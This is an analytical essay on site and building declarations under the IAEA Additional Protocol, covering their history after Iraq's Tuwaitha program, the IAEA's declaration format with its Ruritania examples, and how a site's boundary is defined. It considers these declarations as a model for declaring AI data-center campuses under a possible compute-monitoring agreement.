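# Site and building descriptions under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a model for AI data-center campuses

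## Why nuclear inspectors asked for descriptions of whole sites

A site declaration is a map of a nuclear site with a general description of every building on it. States submit it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state adds to its older safeguards agreement and that follows a 1997 model text, requires the declaration. Before the Protocol, inspectors knew a good deal about the buildings that held declared nuclear material but had almost no official information about other buildings nearby. If states ever agree to limit or monitor large-scale AI computing, they could ask for similar declarations for data-center campuses. How useful those would be depends partly on what the nuclear declarations were meant to achieve.

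### What the older agreements covered

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other member to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. "Comprehensive" means that the state accepts checks on all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA has the right and the obligation to make sure that the checks cover all of this material.

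That promise is very broad, but the inspection procedures that came with it were much narrower. A committee of IAEA member states wrote the model text, INFCIRC/153, between June 1970 and March 1971. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributes the narrow procedures to the negotiators' belief that obtaining nuclear material was the main hurdle to making a weapon. They therefore designed a system to detect missing material. The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium).

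An inspector can check whether plutonium has left a plant by measuring what comes in, what goes out and what is in storage, without seeing the whole plant. So the IAEA and the state negotiate a set of "strategic points" inside each declared facility, such as a reactor or fuel plant. These are the places they consider necessary and sufficient for the job, and routine access is limited to them. The limit reflected both cost and disagreement among governments about how intrusive inspectors should be. The arrangement worked for its own purpose. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement.

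The weakness was undeclared material, which never passes a strategic point. People in the field call a declaration correct if everything on the list is where it should be, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. Inspectors were good at checking correctness but paid little attention to completeness. The agency could in principle demand a "special inspection" at another location, but governments regarded that as an accusation. Before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that many people assumed national intelligence services would detect cheating and tell the agency where to look. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases for uranium centrifuges, but they gave the IAEA no location to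 visit, perhaps because they had none.

### What inspectors found at Tuwaitha

Iraq was an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors had been visiting it for years before the Gulf War. After the war, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA far wider rights there than any safeguards agreement would have, and the agency's teams uncovered a large nuclear weapons program. Prewar estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004) cites later testimony by David Kay, an IAEA inspections official, that the real figure had been 12 to 18 months.

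Part of this work had gone on at the Al Tuwaitha nuclear research center, where Iraq had declared three facilities: two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. Inspectors went to those. In other buildings throughout the same site, which Iraq had never declared and no inspector had visited, the 1991 teams found traces of a whole range of secret work. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, who draw on the IAEA's reports to the Security Council, Iraqi scientists had

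- separated plutonium from uranium targets that they had irradiated without reporting it;
- converted uranium oxide into metal and into the fluoride and chloride compounds used in enrichment;
- built, tested and run equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation, which enriches uranium by sending charged atoms through a magnetic field;
- researched chemical enrichment, and developed neutron initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction in a weapon.

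The secret work also drew on the declared program. Safeguards rules let a state exempt small quantities of nuclear material from inspection, and Iraq used exempted material for secret fuel-cycle research at Tuwaitha. The plutonium work probably relied on the declared program too, since irradiating uranium targets normally requires a reactor, but the Brookhaven history does not state this explicitly.

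Keeping inspectors away from any of this took little ingenuity. They had no routine right to enter anything on the site except the declared facilities, and inside those they could go only to the strategic points. Routine inspections were therefore no more likely to reach an undeclared laboratory a short walk from an inspected reactor than one in a remote desert.

Iraq's production plants, however, were not at the Tuwaitha laboratory site. Iraq had built a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira, electromagnetic separation plants at Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat, some of them not yet running when the war began. Even an honest description of Tuwaitha's buildings would not have included those plants. The Iraqi case therefore supports asking for descriptions of whole sites, but it also shows that those descriptions can leave out much of a weapons program.

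Two other countries gave the IAEA related experience in the same few years. In North Korea in 1992, samples from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon pointed to several rounds of plutonium separation, although the government had admitted to only one. American satellite images then showed two undeclared structures near the plant, apparently disguised waste stores. North Korea called them military facilities and refused entry. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, which North Korea also refused. The matter then went to the Security Council, which also failed to obtain access. In South Africa, which was cooperating, inspectors examined an abandoned critical facility (an installation for testing chain reactions at very low power) just outside the security fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site.

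Rosenthal and colleagues think that North Korea was probably easier to expose because the suspect work was all at or next to declared facilities. A government can use what is already at a declared facility to support a secret project nearby, but inspectors who are already there with sampling kits need only permission to enter the neighboring buildings.

### From Programme 93+2 to the Model Protocol

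The IAEA first tried to make more use of its existing powers. In February 1992 its Board of Governors, the 35-state body that decides safeguards policy, reaffirmed the right to special inspections but said it expected them to be rare. That year it also changed the rule that a state had to send in design information for a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under that rule, a state could nearly finish a plant without telling the IAEA and still comply with its agreement.

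The larger effort was called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), a report to the agency's General Conference, the Secretariat (the agency's staff) presented the programme in December 1993 and was to return with proposals early in 1995. The "+2" presumably refers to that second date. In June 1995 the Secretariat sorted the proposals into two groups. Part 1 contained measures it believed it could take under existing agreements, such as collecting environmental samples (swipes that pick up stray particles of nuclear material) in places inspectors could already enter. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority from each state, including the proposals about whole sites.

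Nuclear companies disliked the idea of describing whole sites. Bruno Pellaud, then the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, reviewed their objections in the IAEA Bulletin while negotiations were still under way (IAEA 1996). Under the proposal at that point, a state would describe every building on a nuclear site and explain its use. Inspectors would also be able to go beyond the strategic points, and some delegations, speaking for plant operators, worried about visits to workshops, storage areas and administrative buildings. One industry paper predicted that collecting the information would take considerable effort and interfere directly with running the plants.

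Pellaud thought that this misread the proposal. The operator of a nuclear site, Pellaud argued, already has an overview of it and employs people for security, safety and safeguards. The information requested was ordinary and would seldom need updating. Inspectors who had come to check the material anyway might spend a few more hours looking into the workshop or the laboratories. Pellaud expected the main burden to fall on governments, which would have to find out about places that had no nuclear material and over which they might have little authority. Pellaud was promoting the reform, and the article began as a speech to the industry's own association, but the answer seems right on the narrow point about buildings, because a company that runs a reactor already knows what its buildings are used for.

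According to the IAEA article, the industry's main question was how it would benefit. Pellaud answered that there would be fewer inspections elsewhere. If a state could show that nothing was amiss at its research centers, the agency would have less reason to visit its power plants so often.

By then Committee 24, the twenty-fourth committee the Board had set up, was working on the text. Any IAEA member could take part, and 61 states and two intergovernmental organizations sent representatives to each of the first three sessions. The committee started from a draft protocol by the Secretariat, which it read article by article in July 1996. It met again in October, in January 1997 and from 2 to 4 April, when it agreed on a final text. The four sessions spanned 29 days in all. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, another Brookhaven paper, attributes the speed to the fairly complete draft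 the committee started with.

Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, which all had large civilian nuclear industries, resisted a stronger text, arguing that it would not apply to the United States. Hirsch credits President Clinton with breaking the deadlock by promising that the United States would apply the new measures as fully as its status under the NPT allowed. The Board approved the Model Protocol on 15 May 1997.

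### What the Protocol added

The Protocol mainly widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The declaration includes uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts and a general description of every building on each nuclear site. Inspectors could previously make routine visits only to strategic points. A state with a protocol must let them into any place on a nuclear site, as a 2002 IAEA booklet explains, and into various other locations on stricter conditions. Hirsch calls this an attempt to turn inspectors from accountants into detectives, but warns against reading it as a right to go anywhere at any time.

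The site declaration is meant to assure inspectors that no undeclared activity is using the staff, equipment and services of a declared site. A nuclear research center has people who know how to handle plutonium, shielded rooms for the work, a way to dispose of radioactive waste, and a ready explanation for all of these. A secret project next door can use them all, and one at Tuwaitha did use some of them.

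Hirsch argues that under the Protocol, inspectors in Iraq could have entered the buildings next to the safeguarded ones if the agency had suspected what was going on there. The site description alone would presumably not have raised that suspicion, because a government hiding plutonium work would have written "workshop" or "store" on the form. Still, a false entry for a building that inspectors are allowed to enter is much riskier for the government than silence about a building they are not allowed to enter. A false entry also gives inspectors something specific to check, such as whether a "store" has any need for heavy shielding.

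The Protocol is voluntary, and most states have now accepted it. On 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, out of 191 with a safeguards agreement. Of the 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board that June, congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force in 2026, which would make 146 if nothing else has changed. Having a protocol in force does not establish that a state has declared everything. According to the same statement, the IAEA had drawn its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states and was still working toward it for 63.

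An AI agreement would run into a similar problem fairly early. Its inspecting body would need to know where large numbers of accelerators are. Accelerators are the chips, such as GPUs, that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. They sit in data halls, often on campuses of many buildings that share power, cooling and staff. Inspectors who perfectly counted the chips in one declared hall would still have no official knowledge of the building next to it, as was roughly the case for the IAEA at Tuwaitha in 1990.

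## What a state declares about each building

Article 2.a.(iii) of the Additional Protocol sets out the duty to describe buildings in two sentences. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a collection of treaty texts, reprints them. The state must give the IAEA a "general description of each building on each site". It has to say what each building is used for and, where the description leaves this unclear, what is inside. The state must also supply a map of the site.

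The state must give a "general description" of each building, so a workshop next to a reactor or fuel plant needs only a line or two. For the reactor or plant itself, the state already fills in a design information questionnaire under its older safeguards agreement, describing the layout, the important equipment and the flow of nuclear material.

The duty to describe "each building" has no exception for small or irrelevant ones. A state must describe the cafeteria even if nobody does nuclear work there. This makes the list longer, but nobody has to decide in advance which buildings matter, a decision Iraq would have made at Tuwaitha. "On each site" limits the duty to buildings inside a boundary, which the state itself draws under a definition elsewhere in the Protocol.

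The state must always declare a building's use, but it must list the contents only if the use does not make them obvious. A building declared as a "cafeteria" probably needs no list, while one declared as a "store" may need one. The article does not specify who decides what is obvious. In practice, the state decides first, when it fills in the form, and the IAEA can ask questions afterwards.

For some other information, such as private research on uranium enrichment, a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out. Article 2.a.(iii) does not qualify the duty to describe each building in this way, so on a plain reading a state cannot excuse leaving out a building by saying that a private tenant would not cooperate.

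### The IAEA's advice on format

The treaty text alone would allow a state to submit a rough sketch and a list with entries such as "Building 7: laboratory". During the negotiations, governments recognized that they would need more guidance than a treaty could hold. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (Services Series No. 11, 2004) provides that guidance. The agency published the first version in August 1997, three months after its Board approved the Model Protocol. It began a revision in mid-2002, collected written comments from states, and finished after meeting with national authorities in London in October 2003.

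The Guidelines are advice, and only the Protocol binds a state. Still, the IAEA reports that all states that had submitted declarations before 2004 had followed the Guidelines, "with minor exceptions". Using the common form takes a state little effort and saves the agency a lot of sorting.

The Guidelines do not seem to have a later edition. The IAEA's page for them gives the date as 2004, and its online catalogue, *Publications advanced search*, lists them beside newer guides on other subjects. One of those, *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols*, updated in 2016, refers readers to the Guidelines for help with site declarations.

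National law can make some of the Guidelines' advice mandatory. For example, the Guidelines mention the size of a building, although Article 2.a.(iii) does not. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires nuclear licensees to supply a site map, the size of each building and the general nature of the activities in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Handbook for Sites* comes with a separate form for building information.

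### What goes into an entry

A state submits a separate declaration for each site, with one entry per building. The IAEA also wants entries for temporary buildings and other relevant structures. Each entry has a number or name that matches a label on the site map. It gives the number of floors and the approximate total floor area (or the building's dimensions). It also states the building's use, and its main contents if the use doesn't make them clear.

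A state does not have to declare a building's past uses, but the agency would find them helpful, particularly if the building once held nuclear material. According to the IAEA's 2016 guidance, declaring them also leaves the state with less to explain later, because inspectors may take environmental samples in any building on a site and a swipe can pick up traces of work that ended long ago.

The map should show the exact boundary, all buildings and other structures, and features such as roads, railways and rivers. It needs a scale and a north arrow. If possible, the state also gives geographical coordinates for at least one point, which the IAEA says makes the buildings easier to find on other maps and on satellite images. With that point, the scale and the north arrow, an analyst can locate everything else shown on the map, then lay it over a recent satellite image and look for roofs with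 no number on the map.

Cross-references and an optional flag for managed access also keep the entries short. States declare nuclear research, the manufacture of sensitive equipment and several other things under separate paragraphs of Article 2, and every declaration and every entry has a number. "3-21" in the reference column means entry 21 of declaration 3, so a building's entry can refer to the research project inside it without describing the project again. Managed access is a visit arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing protected information, and a state can use the flag to warn the agency early that it will want this in a particular building.

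### The research center AEC-NRC

The Guidelines include completed forms for an imaginary country, Ruritania. Its larger site is a nuclear research center, AEC-NRC, which Ruritania describes in 26 entries as of 1 October 2001. Three are for declared nuclear facilities: a pilot enrichment plant, a fuel fabrication and testing plant, and a research reactor. Nineteen are for other buildings, and the last four are for security gates. Here is a selection, in shortened form:

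| Entry | References | Building | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-21, 5-1 | RBE | not given | Small pilot cascade of enrichment centrifuges |
| 4 | | RA-1 | Two floors, 850 m² | Hot cells for examining irradiated fuel |
| 7 | | RA-4 | One floor, 430 m² | Physical protection (managed access) |
| 9 | | RA-6 | Two floors and basement, 450 m² | Heating and air conditioning |
| 15 | | RA-12 | One floor, 1,100 m² | Cafeteria |
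| 19 | | RA-16 | Two floors, 3,000 m² | Radioisotope production, with hot cells |
| 21 | 2-1, 5-1 | RA-18 | One floor, 1,070 m² | Enrichment development and centrifuge manufacturing |
| 23 | | S1 | not given | Security gate |

Hot cells are heavily shielded rooms where operators handle very radioactive objects by remote control.

Ruritania's entry for the centrifuge cascade, the most sensitive building on the site, is one of the shortest. It is a single line that gives no floor area and refers to the design questionnaire Ruritania submitted in 1998. The IAEA does not want states to repeat information from a questionnaire if it is still accurate. The cafeteria has no questionnaire, so its entry gives the number of floors and the floor area, and lists a serving area and a store. To understand the whole site, an inspector therefore has to read the declaration together with the older files on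 the three facilities.

The 19 other buildings total about 18,300 square meters, but the entries are not especially precise. Ruritania leaves basements out of the totals for two buildings, an engineering office and a radiochemistry laboratory. The sample also contains a small error, listing building RA-1 at 850 square meters in total when its main floor and basement add up to 750.

The cross-references matter most for RA-18. Its entry describes an enrichment development center where staff also manufacture centrifuges, and where a government body, the Advanced Projects Agency, leases about a third of the building. The entry does not describe the tenant's work. Reference 2-1 leads to Ruritania's declaration of nuclear research, and to a study of whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could also enrich uranium. Reference 5-1 leads to the declaration of sensitive manufacturing.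 The entry for the centrifuge cascade cites both 5-1 and RA-18. An inspector can follow these numbers from the enrichment plant to the building where staff make its centrifuges, and from there to a tenant studying another possible way to enrich uranium.

### The reactor site RBA

Ruritania's other site is a power station with one 900-megawatt reactor. Its declaration has only 13 entries, and much of the list consists of the kind of supporting plant that a data-center campus also needs:

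- a power house (1,500 m²);
- a water treatment building (300 m²);
- a pump house with electric pumps and diesel backup (360 m²);
- an electrical substation (700 m²);
- a switchyard for switching and transferring power (2,000 m²).

The remaining entries cover the reactor and spent fuel building, a service building, the turbine building, low-level waste, a store, a cafeteria, the entrance, and an administration and security building flagged for managed access.

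Even a dull entry can contain useful information. Ruritania notes that the power house has space for the additional turbines a planned second reactor will need. The first reactor's entry refers to declaration 9, which covers Ruritania's nuclear plans for the next ten years, presumably because the second reactor appears there. If the second reactor were missing from those plans, the agency would have a reason to ask what the empty space was for, even without any secret information.

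### Deadlines, and a change in building RA-18

Article 3 of the Protocol requires a state to submit its first site declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force. The state must then send an update by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. If nothing has changed, it must report that.

In the IAEA's example, Ruritania's protocol enters into force on 30 April 2001. Its first declarations are due by 27 October, and it dates them 14 October. The first update, dated 2 May 2002, covers the last three months of 2001. For the reactor site, Ruritania writes "No change" and submits no entries. For the research center, it submits only one of the 26 entries, for building RA-18, where the Advanced Projects Agency has expanded its work. The agency now leases half of the building's 1,070 square meters of floor space, roughly 180 square meters more than before.

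A state resubmits only the entries that have changed, but it submits each of those in full, with a reference to the old version. If an update does not mention a building, the agency assumes that the old entry still holds. In the model answer, Ruritania's first entry for RA-18 flagged some areas for managed access, but the new entry omits the flag. Whoever wrote the example probably forgot it, but read literally, the update withdraws the flag.

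Annual reporting can leave a change undeclared for more than sixteen months. If a tenant moves into a building on 1 January 2026, the state has 499 days to declare the change, because changes made in calendar year 2026 are due by 15 May 2027. For a move on 31 December 2026, it has 135 days. If changes are spread evenly over the year and every state waits for the deadline, the average delay is a little over ten months.

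States may send corrections and additions at any time. The IAEA encourages them to submit early, partly to avoid "a sudden flood of data on 15 May", but does not require it.

New parties to the Protocol have some flexibility in timing. If 31 December falls within a state's first 180 days, the agency suggests that the first declaration describe the site as of that date. The agency then expects the first annual update in May of the second year after entry into force, rather than May of the first. The maximum gap stays the same because the initial declaration already covers everything up to the new year.

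A short-lived change may go undeclared. The IAEA asks that the information in an update be valid on the last day of the period, normally 31 December, so an update might omit a temporary building that goes up in February and comes down in October. The agency asks for a final report after a research project stops, but it asks for nothing similar for buildings. It could perhaps argue that the building must be declared because the Protocol says an update is for the whole calendar year, but a state could cite the agency's request for year-end information to leave it out.

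A state must report changes to declared facilities much sooner than changes to the rest of a site. Under the standard arrangements reproduced in the IAEA's 2016 guidance, it must report a significant change to a reactor or fuel plant as soon as it decides to make the change. For small users of nuclear material, the limit is 30 days after the change. The state updates its description of the rest of the site annually, including new workshops and laboratories that have no declared nuclear material. A satellite could easily photograph such a building long before the state declares it.

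### Asking for clarification

Under Article 2.c, the IAEA can ask a state to amplify or clarify anything it has declared under Article 2, as far as this is relevant to safeguards. The IAEA describes such requests as routine. Replies have no fixed deadline, but the agency indicates how urgent each request is. The state may reply on a form or in an ordinary letter, and the reply becomes part of the numbered series of declarations.

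The agency could reasonably ask about RA-18. In its site update, Ruritania reports that the tenant has expanded its work in the building. On the same day, it updates three projects in its list of nuclear research, but not the laser study in RA-18. Under the rule about silence, the old description of that study still holds, so the tenant has more space but, as far as the agency can tell, the same project. There may be an innocent explanation, such as new work that states do not have to declare. The mismatch is probably accidental, since the example is only meant to demonstrate a form, but someone comparing two real declarations would notice this kind of discrepancy, and a letter would be an easy way to clear it up.

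The answer is still the state's own account, but the agency can compare it with other information, such as purchasing records or environmental samples, and it can visit. Before visiting to settle a question or inconsistency, the agency normally has to give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

### What the form leaves out

A site declaration contains no floor plans or equipment lists. For the reactor site, Ruritania does not give the substation's capacity, the flow through the pumps or the number of turbines in the power house. The only output figure in the declaration is the reactor's 900 megawatts. Site declarations also have no place for the date a use began, the number of people who work in a building or the power it draws.

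There is also no column for the occupant. We know about the tenant in RA-18 only because Ruritania chose to mention it under the general description. The requirement is stricter for places outside the site. If the IAEA asks about an outside location that may serve the site's activities, Article 2.b.(ii) requires the state to make every reasonable effort to identify who is working there, and the reply form has a column for this.

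The drafters left out detail deliberately. According to the IAEA's 1997 report on the negotiations, the Board sought language that balanced the concerns of individual states against effective measures. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the committee's starting draft came with an annotated outline of the information states would provide. The IAEA later explained that it had tried to cover everything relevant without burdening states with "excessive or irrelevant reporting", and that it had weighed the benefits of more information against the cost of regularly providing and using it. Agency staff have to read every entry from every site, and a floor plan that is a year out of date may cause them more trouble than having no floor plan.

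Commercial secrecy was another concern, and the Protocol's preamble requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A competitor can learn very little from a line such as "mechanical and optical workshops".

An inspector also learns little from the entry. Building RA-16 has 3,000 square meters of floor space and an extensive hot cell complex, and Ruritania declares that it produces radioisotopes there. The same entry would fit if technicians were also separating plutonium in some of the cells. The agency does learn that the building has hot cells, how large it is and where to find it.

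## How the Protocol defines the edge of a site

A state has to describe every building on a site. A workshop just inside the boundary therefore gets an entry in the declaration, and inspectors can visit it faster and on fewer conditions than a workshop just outside. Article 18.b of the Protocol defines a site as an area that the state has marked out on paper, plus certain nearby installations that count because of their purpose, whether or not the state included them in that area.

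### The area the state has already marked out

The Protocol's definition of a site starts with the area "delimited by" the state in its design information for a facility. A facility is a reactor, a fuel-cycle plant, a separate store, or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. The effective kilogram is a weighted unit, equal to one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Places that customarily use one effective kilogram or less are "locations outside facilities". The state delimits their sites too, in the simpler information it supplies about them.

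The design information questionnaire included a site plan before the Protocol existed. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reprints the IAEA Secretariat's 1996 explanation to governments. The plan shows the premises and perimeter of the facility, with its buildings, railways, roads and rivers, and the state defines all of this when it prepares the questionnaire. The agency already had a boundary for each site in its files, so the negotiators did not have to invent one.

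But states had drawn those boundaries for a different purpose. Ruritania completed the questionnaire for its research reactor in 1982, fifteen years before the Model Protocol. Routine inspectors could then go only to strategic points inside the facility, so a large perimeter had no drawback for a government. Under the Protocol, the same line determines which buildings the state must describe and which ones inspectors can enter most easily, so a government now has a reason to prefer a smaller site.

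### Nearby installations that provide or use services

A site also includes all installations co-located with the facility or smaller location "for the provision or use of essential services". Article 18.b names three kinds:

- hot cells for processing irradiated materials that contain no nuclear material;
- installations for treating, storing and disposing of waste;
- buildings associated with the manufacturing that a state declares under Article 2.a.(iv), such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, nuclear-grade graphite or reactor control rods.

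The Protocol includes hot cells that contain no nuclear material. Technicians might use them to examine steel from a reactor vessel or to package radioactive cobalt for hospitals, but the shielding and remote handling equipment would also be useful to someone who wanted to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. Hot cells that do hold nuclear material normally belong to a declared facility or smaller location anyway.

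Article 18.b treats a centrifuge workshop next to a reactor as a service to the reactor, although it is not really one. In Ruritania, Rotating Machines Inc. makes centrifuges in building RA-18 of the nuclear research center, with a capacity of about 200 a year. Ruritania could not exclude that building from the site by redrawing the boundary. Ruritania's graphite and heavy water plants also do listed work, but they have their own addresses, so Ruritania declares them separately and neither is on a site.

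The word "use" is at least as important as "provision". A secret laboratory beside a declared reactor would probably use the reactor's waste treatment plant or hot cells rather than provide any services itself. If the definition covered only providers, a state could leave out the kind of building that worried the drafters after Tuwaitha.

Read literally, though, "use" covers far too much. Suppose a bakery next to a reactor buys steam from the site's boiler house. It is nearby and uses a service, but presumably nobody wants it declared. The IAEA's Guidelines narrow the phrase to services "essential to the nuclear activities of the site". That still doesn't clearly exclude the bakery, because the same boiler house may heat the reactor building, so someone would have to apply common sense.

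"Co-located" is vague as well. Neither the Protocol nor the Guidelines give a distance, and the Guidelines use "near" and "adjacent" without defining them. A useful connection is clearly not enough by itself. Another Ruritanian company, General Radioisotopes Ltd., is building ten connected hot cells with a total volume of about 32 cubic meters, more than five times the volume at which a state must declare the construction of hot cells. Some of the radioisotopes will come from the reactor at the research center, but the company is at a separate address, so its cells are not part of the site.

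Once the builders leave, Ruritania submits a last entry for the construction project, and Article 2.a.(iv) does not oblige it to mention the cells again. If the company had built them beside the reactor, they would have stayed in the site declaration for as long as the site existed.

### Facilities that have shut down

A closed-down facility still has a site. Its operations have stopped and its nuclear material is gone, but the state has not decommissioned it. According to the Secretariat's 1996 explanation, decommissioning means removing or disabling the essential structures and equipment, so that the facility is not used to store nuclear material and can no longer process it. The ground does not have to be pristine. Until a plant is decommissioned, someone could restart it, and the Secretariat wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that nobody had.

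Under the Guidelines, the site lasts until the state declares the facility decommissioned and the agency agrees, so the state cannot end it just by switching off the reactor.

The rule is looser for smaller locations, which count after closing only if they have hot cells or were used for work related to uranium conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. Article 18.b does not give a reason for this limit, but it is probably that many small users of nuclear material are universities and hospitals. A chemistry department that gives up its few hundred grams of uranium compounds is left with the same benches and fume hoods as any other chemistry department. A hot cell, however, remains useful for a weapons program after the laboratory closes, and a new one would be hard to build unnoticed.

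A small user that is still operating has a site even if it poses no plausible risk, but the site can be tiny. In the IAEA's example, a hospital has depleted uranium shielding in a radiation therapy unit, and the site could be a single room. The agency would prefer the state to request an exemption from safeguards for the shielding, which removes the site. Exemption carries some risk, since Iraq misused exempted material at Tuwaitha, but the state may still have to report the material under another article.

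The site of a facility, and of most small locations that do nuclear work, should normally include at least one whole building. For example, a state that runs centrifuges in a basement should normally declare the whole building as part of the site.

### The tests in the 2004 Guidelines

The IAEA considers the area of most sites obvious, and offers additional tests for the few that are not. These are advice, like the rest of the Guidelines. Some simple made-up cases show roughly how they work:

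| Test | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The state defines the area. | A visitor center inside the state's line does nothing for the reactor. | On the site |
| Most sites are one piece of land, but some have separate areas. | A public road runs between a reactor and its waste store. | One site in two areas, preferably with an explanation |
| Ownership should not decide. | A utility sells the workshop that repairs its reactor pumps, and the new owner goes on repairing them. | Still on the site |
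| Supporting plant counts if it is co-located. | A cooling tower stands beside the turbine building. | On the site |
| Ordinary utilities elsewhere do not count. | A substation 10 kilometers away feeds the reactor and a town. | Not on the site |
| An adjacent installation may count even if it is outside the usual perimeter. | Reactor operators train on a simulator across the street. | On the site |
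| The state should explain an odd-looking boundary. | The line runs straight, except where it bends inward around one laboratory. | The state should explain the bend |
| At universities and former nuclear centers, relevance to the nuclear work decides. | A center that now mostly studies crops still has one research reactor, and a greenhouse. | Greenhouse not on the site |

Whether a state must declare a utility depends entirely on its location. The state must declare a substation beside the turbine hall but not a distant one, even though the distant one may be just as important to the reactor. The agency does not explain the difference, but a site that extended along every power line and water main would have no natural end. It would also be hard to make use of a reactor's staff and shielded rooms from a substation many kilometers away. The agency's list of co-located supporting plant includes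 substations, cooling towers, water treatment, decontamination, storage for shielded casks, mechanical workshops and general stores.

The IAEA gives a training center and computing services as examples of adjacent installations outside the usual perimeter. It does not specify what the computers would do, but calculations for the reactor's fuel would be an obvious candidate. A bank's data center next door would provide nothing essential to the nuclear work.

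The agency also wants the site declaration to include nearby buildings that house the nuclear research a state declares under other articles. Research is not among the three kinds of installation that Article 18.b lists, and it is not obviously the "provision or use of essential services" either. A state could object that the Guidelines are not binding. The agency could reply that the three kinds are only examples, since they follow the word "including", and that a research laboratory is likely to use the site's waste plant or hot cells. Most governments probably wouldn't argue, since they have to declare the research anyway.

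Article 18.b does not mention ownership, so the advice to ignore ownership fits the text. The advice is needed because nuclear research centers sell and lease buildings. However, the agency's own sample site leaves out three buildings that have passed to private companies.

At a university or a former nuclear center, the agency suggests that the state describe other nearby buildings in an attachment, especially those that once held nuclear material. The attachment does not make them part of the site. It mainly helps inspectors plan their work, but knowing about an old uranium laboratory could also help them explain uranium found in a swipe sample from the building next to it.

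### Where the line and the list disagree

Everything inside the boundary the state draws is part of the site, even a cafeteria. An installation outside the boundary is part of the site only if it is nearby and provides or uses an essential service. If the state draws the boundary around all such installations, the site is the area inside it.

Ruritania could instead draw a tight line around only the reactor, service building and turbine building at its power station. The pump house, substation, water treatment building and low-level waste building would be outside the line but still belong to the site, because they are nearby and the reactor depends on them. The 70-square-meter cafeteria would probably no longer be part of the site. A tight line therefore gains the state very little, as long as everyone knows what each building is for.

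The agency can apply a list of functions only if it knows what happens in a building, and a government with a secret laboratory would describe it as something unrelated to the reactor, or not describe it at all. If a building is inside the line, however, the state must declare it and inspectors can enter it, whatever it is for. The list is therefore a good way to catch known supporting facilities that a state has left out through carelessness or a narrow reading, but for hidden work the agency depends much more on the line, which the state draws itself.

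There are decent arguments for letting the state draw the site boundary. The government knows who controls the land and has to make sure that inspectors can get in. Defining the site only by a list would also lead to disputes over every minor building. The agency has some protection because it can compare the new map with the plan in the old questionnaire. It recommends that the state explain an area that looks "idiosyncratic", for instance because the state seems to have changed it to exclude a building or because the site is in several pieces. The state can decline to explain, but the agency can still ask about places outside the boundary.

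Article 18.b does not specify who settles a disagreement about a site's boundary, although the first draft gave the IAEA a say.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Secretariat submitted its draft protocol to the Board on 6 May 1996. Most of the definition of a site survived the negotiations, including the phrase about essential services, but three changes affect what counts:

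| | Secretariat's draft, May 1996 | Model Protocol, May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the area | The state, "as agreed by the Agency" | The state |
| Closed-down places | Mentioned in the article on access, with no limit on smaller locations | Part of the definition, with a limit on smaller locations |
| Waste | "radioactive waste treatment, storage and disposal facilities" | "installations for the treatment, storage and disposal of waste" |

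Governments had until 1 August 1996 to send written comments. According to the IAEA's 1997 report on the negotiations, the committee's chairman issued a text in October with alternative wordings wherever delegations still disagreed. Comparing the draft with the final version shows what changed but not why. The third volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (2010) covers how the text developed, article by article.

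Deleting "as agreed by the Agency" was probably the most important change. The draft would have required a state to persuade the agency before leaving out a building, whereas the final text lets the state draw the boundary and the agency has to raise any objection afterwards. Some governments presumably did not want an international body to have a veto over which land was open to its inspectors. The phrase might also have caused the agency trouble, because a state could have kept a boundary under negotiation for years and argued that until then there was no agreed site to inspect.

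The change on closed-down places looks more like a fix for an inconsistency. In the draft, inspectors had access to closed-down locations, but the duty to describe buildings applied only to sites with a facility or a small location still in use. Adding closed-down places to the definition made access and description apply to the same places. The limit on smaller locations also seems to come from the Secretariat. Its 1996 explanation, as Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce it, applied almost the same limit to decommissioned ones.

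The final text is slightly wider for waste, since it no longer requires the waste to be radioactive. The switch from "facilities" to "installations" was probably just careful drafting, because "facility" has a special meaning in the Protocol that doesn't normally cover a waste shed.

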